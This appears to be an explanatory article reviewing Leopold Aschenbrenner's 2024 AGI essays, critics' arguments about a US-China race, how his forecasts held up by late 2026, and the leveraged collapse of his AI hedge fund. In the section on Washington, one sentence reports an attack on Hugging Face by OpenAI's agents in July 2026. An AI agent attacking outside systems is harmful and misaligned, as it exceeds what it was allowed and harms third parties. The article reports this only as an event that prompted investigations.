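
### What he wanted done

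To protect model weights, *Lock Down the Labs* proposes data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, security-cleared staff working in sealed rooms, approval from several people before any code runs, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency. The same rules would cover data centres that run models for customers. Aschenbrenner thought these protections would take years to build and that no company could build them without the government. Google DeepMind, which he considered perhaps the most secure developer, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 might keep out North Korea and level 4 would give some chance against the most capable states. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) likewise concluded that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security.

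Aschenbrenner thought protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting model weights, because companies were already discovering the methods that AGI would use. He estimated that getting these secrets would help China as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power, and warned that without better security the key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months. He proposed vetting and monitoring the few dozen people who needed to know the details of each discovery. He pointed out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But the research organisation RAND describes such insights as spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise, which makes them far harder to contain than weights. Trading firms also don't usually have to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

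He opposed building the largest data centres in the Middle East, where a government could seize them or help someone copy the weights. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* proposes building them in the United States, powering them with natural gas, and loosening environmental review and permitting. He was less worried about chip factories in Japan and South Korea. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and building AGI data centres abroad to storing nuclear weapons there.

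The government programme in *IV. The Project* could stop short of literal nationalisation. Aschenbrenner imagined the companies merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. He wanted the Senate to confirm key officials and allied countries to take part in the programme. Apart from security, his main reason for government control was that no chief executive should personally command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

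All this was also meant to help with alignment. A two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion if its safety measurements looked doubtful, while a two-month lead would force it to continue. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and non-proliferation.

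### Objections to the race

In *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), the AI governance researcher Gideon Futerman objected that presenting AI this way helps cause the race it describes. If people see a technology as a matter of national survival, secrecy and emergency powers seem sensible and cooperation seems naive. Aschenbrenner could reply that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive", and that Beijing would notice AI's revenue and abilities whatever he wrote. That would answer the objection if he had only made a forecast, but he also wrote that "the United States must win" and dismissed hopes for a safety treaty as fanciful, which is advice that can change what governments do.

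Aschenbrenner's argument against treaties is better than his tone suggests. If a few months' lead can be decisive, a government that secretly breaks an agreement can win before anyone responds. Cold War arms control was more stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would not have changed the balance. But someone who doubts that a few months' lead would be decisive has much less reason to give up on a treaty.

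Other critics denied that a Manhattan Project for AI was inevitable. The wartime programme had no rich private industry to absorb, whereas AI companies have investors, customers and lobbyists. Governments can also regulate or buy a dangerous technology without running its development. Aschenbrenner can answer that he allowed for something as loose as defence contracting. That looser prediction is easier to believe but harder to disprove, since AI companies already sell to the Pentagon. A better test would be whether the companies merge and work at a secure site under a single chain of command.

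The objection about escalation is the strongest because it accepts Aschenbrenner's premises. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival acquire a weapon that could disarm it. It would sabotage the rival's project, first with spies and cyberattacks and eventually perhaps with missiles aimed at data centres. They expected the threat of sabotage to deter any bid for dominance, and called the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Futerman similarly argued that if superintelligence is as powerful as supporters of a race believe, racing to build it risks both war between great powers and loss of control over the AI.

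Aschenbrenner saw the problem and wrote that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", because states would want to disable enemy data centres before the leader got too far ahead to catch. He proposed guarding the data centres, getting far enough ahead that resistance was hopeless, and then offering the deal. But China would have most reason to attack just before resistance became hopeless, and it would have to trust a promise from a country that could, on his account, destroy its nuclear deterrent. He could fairly reply that sabotage may fail and that holding back gives no protection if China presses ahead, but neither reply makes the two-year lead a calm period in which to work on alignment.

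### The forecasts after one year

A public audit in June 2025 calculated the values that Aschenbrenner's trend lines implied for that date and compared them with company statements, analysts' estimates and research papers. It concluded that his estimates mostly held up.

| Forecast | Value on his trend | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training cluster | About 300,000 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) | 100,000 to 150,000 |
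| Power for that cluster | 0.3 gigawatts | About 0.15 gigawatts |
| World AI investment in 2025 | About $300 billion | About $320 billion at four companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips made in 2025 | 15 to 20 million | 12 to 16 million |
| AI's share of US electricity | About 3% | 2.3% to 2.9%, counting capacity not yet running |
| One company's yearly AI revenue, early 2025 | $10 billion | $13 billion at Microsoft |

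The computing power used to train xAI's Grok 3 was about a third of an order of magnitude above the trend, and that used for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models was a third to half an order of magnitude below it.

The audit supports Aschenbrenner's forecasts about algorithms much less than those about money and hardware. It multiplied published savings from better optimisers, model designs and data to get a total gain of roughly 3.5-fold to tenfold since GPT-4, then spread that gain over 15 months. The result was about 0.55 OOMs a year, close to Aschenbrenner's rate. But GPT-4 was 27 months old by then, and over 27 months the same gains come to only 0.24 to 0.44 OOMs a year. Secret improvements inside the companies would raise that figure, and published savings that fail to hold in large training runs would lower it. The audit's estimate for unhobbling, 0.56 OOMs a year, is a rough conversion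 from test scores.

### The forecasts up to December 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted that a big technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026. He extended the trend in OpenAI's revenue, which was doubling every six months, and called this method very naive. The prediction came close. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) passed $47 billion in May, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) put it above $65 billion in August. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, date the $65 billion figure to the end of July and put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion.

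The two companies together had therefore passed $100 billion, but neither had done so alone. Google and Microsoft probably hadn't either, since an estimate that You and Bye cite put the whole generative AI market at about $175 billion in June. If revenue doubles every six months, $65 billion in late July would grow to $100 billion in late November, about five months later than he forecast. The comparison slightly favors Anthropic, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies as revenue.

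Aschenbrenner expected a cluster of about one gigawatt around 2026. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts. A data centre may not devote all its power to one training run, but the 2025 shortfall against his projection has mostly gone.

The rest of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on his forecast that AI research will be automated by the end of 2027. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. An AI researcher's job includes projects that last weeks, so these agents are not yet the automated researchers he described. OpenAI's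 target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, a few months after his date. His timeline, which many people thought absurd in 2024, now looks slightly optimistic.

### China and the leaked breakthroughs

The 12-to-24-month period in his warning ended in June 2026. No public evidence shows that China stole the key methods, though successful espionage would leave little of it. China does have the breakthrough he was most worried about, training by reinforcement learning, which was on his list of secrets to protect. DeepSeek published its version about four months after OpenAI released a model trained this way.

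Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which matters more to a military. The true gap is larger, because American companies hold back stronger models. Aschenbrenner had expected American developers to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but on the public evidence they are not that far ahead.

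Aschenbrenner would probably say that the labs didn't keep their secrets. But a capable rival can also work out a method independently after seeing it work in a product, and vetting lab employees can't prevent that. If this is mostly how China kept up, tighter security would have delayed it by months, while his plan for alignment needed a year or two. His case for protecting model weights is stronger, because a rival can't reconstruct a trained model just from seeing that it works.

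### Washington and The Project

Aschenbrenner's essays reached politically connected readers. Ivanka Trump recommended them on X in September 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI its leading recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a programme might work, cites both the commission and the essays. It warns that a programme built on existing supply chains could put Chinese sabotage devices inside American data centres.

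This shows that his ideas were circulating, but not that he persuaded the commission. Congress created it in 2000 to study the security risks of trade with China, and it had little need for him to suggest a race. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was also common before he used it.

The government has not built anything like The Project. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, and his order compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The programme gives scientists data, models and computing power, but leaves the AI companies separate and in charge of their own work. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, while it was in court against the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. According to Transformer, Congress had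 three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI as of 4 December 2026, but none had become law. They would let the government test models and block dangerous ones, an approach Aschenbrenner thought too slow.

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was a mild version of this, and it led to investigations, draft laws and a lawsuit from California. His deadline for The Project is the end of 2028.

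## The investment fund, from 2024 to November 2026

On the day the essays came out, Aschenbrenner announced that he was starting an investment firm that would bet on AGI and superintelligence arriving before 2030. He told Patel that if this was wrong, "the firm is not going to do that well."

### Reasons and first backers

Aschenbrenner thought financial markets had not priced in AGI. As an economist, he used to believe that prices reflect what investors can know. He had since decided that small groups, such as AI researchers in San Francisco, sometimes foresee things the market doesn't. He thought a similar group had done so when it bet against the market before COVID. If AGI were priced in tomorrow, he told Patel, an investor could "maybe make 100x".

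He also expected capital to matter a great deal in the decade after AGI, when his own skills might be worth little because machines had them too. A friend joked that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI came, he would already have turned his talent into money, and if it didn't, he would still be smart and in his twenties.

The other attraction was independence. Aschenbrenner said most people who understood AI worked at the labs or in other jobs where they couldn't speak openly, and he wanted the firm to be a "brain trust" that could speak in public and advise important people. Patel mentioned that Peter Thiel's old hedge fund had been described as a think tank inside a hedge fund. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Thiel's fund had blown up, then said he would try to build that kind of think tank.

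The first investors were Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; and Friedman's investing partner, Daniel Gross. They reportedly put in $225 million (Son, 2026, *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*). Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had once worked for Thiel's fund, became director of research. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund.

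### The planned sequence of bets

Aschenbrenner planned to buy companies connected to AI only once AI made up enough of their sales to move their share prices. If AI is 3% of a company's revenue, doubling its AI sales raises total revenue by 3%, but if AI is half of revenue, doubling them raises it by 50%. This was why Nvidia had been the right purchase in 2023 and TSMC, which made Nvidia's chips, had not.

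By 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the investment opportunity was spreading to TSMC, memory chips and electricity, and the fund later also bought heavily into data centres. He thought Google would become an attractive investment once its AI revenue approached $100 billion. He expected to bet against bonds much later, because people who anticipated explosive growth would borrow to build and see less reason to save, which would raise interest rates and lower the price of existing bonds. He thought shares would eventually fall too, and that he would also have to guess correctly about nationalisation.

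He said the order and timing were critical. The firm had to be able to survive being wrong a few times, for example if AI stagnated for a year, and he told Patel that "not blowing up is task number one and two".

### Two years of gains

The fund faced an early test in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model and AI shares fell. Graham Duncan, who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had already been following DeepSeek, thought the market was overreacting, and bought. Another success, with Intel, owed more to luck, because nothing in the essays' trend lines pointed to the US government taking a stake in the company. In early 2025 the fund held call options (rights to buy at a fixed price) on about $459 million of Intel shares, which climbed that summer after the government and Nvidia each invested.

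The table combines the 47% return that Goldman reported for the first half of 2025, later figures from Varun's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), and the loss that Aschenbrenner reported to investors in November 2026. The last column is calculated by multiplication and is approximate because some returns may be before fees.

| Period | Return | Value of $1 invested at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
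| First half of 2025 | +47% | $1.47 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +33% | $1.96 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +56% | $3.05 |
| First half of 2026 | +439% | $16.44 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% | $5.75 |

Press reports said the fund had gained 270% in 2026 by the end of May. That fits the total gain of more than 1,000% since launch that the Wall Street Journal reported in June, and it implies that the fund grew by another 46% in June. Someone who invested at the start of 2025 was therefore still far ahead after the crash, but someone who joined on 1 July 2026 had 35 cents left of each dollar by the end of September.

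Outsiders followed the fund through its 13F filings, the quarterly disclosures that large US managers must make of their US-listed shares and options. Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that the fund had also bought into the cloud company CoreWeave and the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining. Bitcoin miners own the power connections that AI data centres need. The filings leave out short positions, most private holdings and foreign shares, so they did not show the fund's stake in SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips.

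The filing for the first quarter of 2026 also listed $8.46 billion of put options. A put is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, and it gains value when the share falls. The $8.46 billion is the value of the shares the options covered, called the notional value, not what the fund paid. If a put on $100 of shares costs $5, the filing lists it as $100, although the buyer can lose only $5. The fund had therefore spent and risked less than $8.46 billion. The filing covers only holdings on 31 March, so it doesn't show what protection the fund still had in July.

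### How large the fund was

Reports of the fund's peak size range from $20 billion to $45 billion. Son and NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI* put its assets at $45 billion at the start of July 2026 and about $10 billion by the end of the month. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which draws on the Financial Times, says the fund managed "more than $20bn" before the crisis, and other reports gave $24 billion. Calcalist, citing Reuters, gives roughly $16 billion for the public shares alone.

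None of these reports defines its figure. If the $45 billion all belonged to investors, July's 67% loss would be $30 billion, as the Wall Street Journal reported, but would leave $15 billion, not $10 billion. If the $45 billion included borrowed money and investors' share was nearer $24 billion, the same percentage loss would leave $8 billion, which is closer to $10 billion but makes a $30 billion loss impossible. The smaller figures may also be older, since $24 billion at the end of May would have become $35 billion by the end of June at the rate the fund was growing.

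The fund had a little over $1.5 billion in October 2025. Its later returns alone would have turned that into about $13 billion by mid-2026, so whichever of these figures is right, the fund must also have taken in a lot of new money or borrowed a lot. The percentages are more reliable than the dollar totals because they come from the fund's own letters.

### How borrowing works against a fund

Son mentions reports that the fund invested with borrowed money, at leverage of up to 400%, or $4 of holdings for each dollar of its own capital.

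If a fund with $1 of capital borrows $3, it can buy $4 of shares. A 25% fall in the shares would then wipe out its capital. If they fall by 10%, the fund loses 40 cents, or 40% of its capital. It then has 60 cents of capital and $3.60 of shares, so its holdings have risen from four to six times its capital without it buying any more. A lender that allows holdings of only four times capital will issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell $1.20 of its shares to get back to four times. Those sales can lower the price again and lead to another margin call.

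If Aschenbrenner's whole fund had been leveraged four times, a 17% fall in its holdings would have been enough to produce July's 67% loss. But according to Son's source, about a third of the holdings were in private companies, whose recorded value doesn't change from day to day. Those stakes reduced the percentage loss, but they were hard to sell when the banks wanted cash.

### July 2026

On a Friday in late July, Aschenbrenner reported the 439% gain to the fund's investors and invited them to add money by 1 August, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. AI shares were already falling. Investors in the market had begun to doubt that the heavy spending on data centres would pay off, and the fund's large positions in SK Hynix and CoreWeave lost value.

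The fund also had short positions, but Aschenbrenner wrote in his November letter that they had failed to offset the losses, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026). A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less. Aschenbrenner had shorted the American memory maker Micron and software companies such as Adobe, whose work he expected AI to take over. The software shorts were a poor hedge because they rested on the same belief as the purchases. When investors become less sure that AI will transform the economy, chip shares fall and the companies that AI was supposed to ruin look safer.

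NDTV reported that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America had financed the fund as it grew, and that some banks had offered to lend it four to five times its capital. Barclays had turned the fund away because so much of its money was in one sector. As prices fell, the lenders asked for more and more collateral, and Aschenbrenner began selling.

He also tried to raise cash from the fund's stake in Anthropic, worth about $5 billion. Dina (2026) retells the Wall Street Journal's account of that week in *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*. Aschenbrenner had once told an investor that only the world's most liquid markets could do justice to a bet on AGI, but these shares were private. Anthropic had to approve any transfer, so the fund could approach only firms that already owned some. On Wednesday 29 July it offered them a 20% discount and gave them 12 hours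 to decide. David Mann, one of the people it called, immediately concluded that Aschenbrenner "was being forced to sell".

The fund kept its Anthropic shares, despite the headline of Dina's article. Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund, had heard about the trouble and called Aschenbrenner. After a night of negotiation, it bought most of his public portfolio at a discount, just before markets opened on Thursday. Citadel gained when some of the shares recovered soon afterwards.

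"We let you down this month," Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that evening. He took full responsibility, though he also blamed short sellers who had targeted his holdings. The short sellers may well have made things worse, since traders who suspect that a fund must sell have good reason to sell first, but they can do this only to a fund whose lenders can force it to sell.

### From August to the relaunch talks

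The fund returned to the market within a week with a $400 million position, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). Aschenbrenner had promised to run the public portfolio without borrowed money while he drew lessons from the crash.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, has reportedly subpoenaed banks over the affair. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean that the fund or its lenders broke any rule.

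Huxiu reported that the fund's disclosed holdings came to $1.58 billion by 30 September. They again included many AI shares and options, which the fund had rebuilt before AI shares fell again in October, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. Buying options is safer than borrowing because the buyer can't lose more than the price paid and never gets a margin call. But options still magnify gains and losses, so a fund with no loans can carry a good deal of risk.

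In mid-November, Hedgeweek reported that the fund was talking to banks and investors about "Situational Awareness 2.0", which would involve borrowing again and perhaps taking new outside money in 2027. JPMorgan had withdrawn its credit. Jefferies, one of the banks in the new talks, had previously turned the fund down because of worries about its hedging. The firm had grown from eight employees in June to about 30.

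Aschenbrenner's letter of 24 November was more cautious. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund was up 88.5% for the year to September, had stopped borrowing and shorting, and was not taking new money for now. He was looking for a chief risk officer. He expected to short again one day and possibly to borrow again, at lower levels. He promised investors volatility but "existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". He had made much the same promise in 2024, so the risk officer's power to overrule him will matter more than the promise's wording.

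The Anthropic stake he failed to sell has risen sharply in value. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and closed the first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. By 4 December the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. The $5 billion estimate of the stake dates from July, when investors valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. If the fund has sold nothing, its stake was worth roughly $10 billion in early December, about as much as Hedgeweek's figure for the entire fund in November, and the fund may now depend more on this one company than it ever did on memory chips.

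### The forecast, the timing and the leverage

The Decoder argues that Aschenbrenner could be right about AI but wrong about the timing and the leverage. The construction boom he predicted is happening, and the essays' forecasts have mostly held up. Elon Musk wrote in November that Aschenbrenner was right about superintelligence but that timing matters enormously on such a volatile curve, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). A month of falling chip shares is weak evidence about when machines will be able to do AI research.

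If his 67% loss is weak evidence about AGI, so is his 439% profit, because both depended on what other investors were willing to pay. Admirers who treated the returns as proof of his foresight can't consistently dismiss the crash as irrelevant to it.

AGI could also arrive on schedule and still disappoint shareholders. Cassidy (2026), in *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?*, notes that the boom rests on the assumption that a few American companies will dominate and that customers will pay high prices for their best models. Cheap competition could undermine that assumption without slowing the technology. Patel raised a similar worry in 2024, when he pointed out that even the owners of the first steam engines captured only a little of the Industrial Revolution's value.

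Still, the leverage can't be separated so neatly from the forecast. The fund manager Cliff Asness joked to The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly". The Kelly formula gives the size of bet that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For an investor who can borrow, it is roughly

leverage = (expected yearly return − cost of borrowing) ÷ (yearly volatility)².

For shares with a volatility of 50% a year, high but not unusual for AI stocks, the denominator is 0.25. Leverage of four then makes sense only for an investor who expects the shares to beat the cost of borrowing by 100 percentage points a year. An investor who expects 50 points should stop at two, and many professionals use half of what the formula gives because their expectations may be wrong.

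So an investor who borrows heavily shows great confidence about the next few months. Aschenbrenner's essays supported a view about where AI would be by 2027 or 2030. They gave him no reason to rule out a fall of a fifth in chip shares on the way there, and he had told Patel that AI might stagnate for a year. The collapse therefore counts against his claim to know the path, and heavily against his judgement of risk by the standard he set himself. He has more or less accepted this. In remarks to the New Yorker that Varun quotes, he described an "arrogant West Coast attitude" towards East Coast investors and added, "But the market humbled us."

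### The forecaster as investor

Aschenbrenner wanted the fund partly so that he could speak freely, a claim that has some credibility because he had turned down OpenAI's money for the same reason. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund was a "theory of change": by risking his own money, Aschenbrenner would gain a hearing in finance that an essayist would not get. The argument has some merit, since Aschenbrenner lost a fortune in a month, while a pundit who is wrong about AI loses very little. His views on AGI also predate the fund, so he didn't invent them to sell it.

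A former governance researcher at OpenAI told Goldman that some people who worry about extinction "basically think he sold out", and others objected to his using AGI hype and a race with China to raise money. Profit doesn't make a forecast false, but an owner of public shares can make money if other people come to believe the forecast, whether or not it is true, as long as he sells before they change their minds. This gives him more reason to sound confident than a salaried researcher has.

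In his November letter, Aschenbrenner predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach more than $1 trillion in yearly revenue by the end of 2027. Professional investors expected $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic, according to ifeng. Anthropic was Aschenbrenner's largest private holding, and its value had risen about 14.8-fold since he bought in early 2025. Because of this stake, Avi Blizovsky of the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026) warned readers to treat the forecasts with care. In Aschenbrenner's favour, his investors knew what he owned, and he admitted that he had assumed the curve behind one key prediction, the automation of Anthropic's research, and had not fitted it to data.

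The conflict of interest is greater over policy than over forecasts. He had argued for government control of AGI and much stricter security at the labs, and his fund now owns billions of dollars of shares in one of those labs, Anthropic. A government takeover might lose his investors billions or make them a large profit, depending on the terms. If he learned that Anthropic guarded its models badly, saying so publicly could lower the value of the fund's shares. When he criticized OpenAI's security in 2024, he had already lost his job there and had little else to lose.

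He is freer than an employee in some ways, since no HR department can warn him for writing to a board. But he answers to investors, and would answer to banks again if he resumed borrowing. A fund manager also has good commercial reasons to keep his best thinking private. The letter was two pages longer than the essays of 2024. He addressed it to his investors, and the public could read it only because a stock analyst posted it online. The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) took it as a sign of how far Silicon Valley's and Wall Street's views of AI had diverged.
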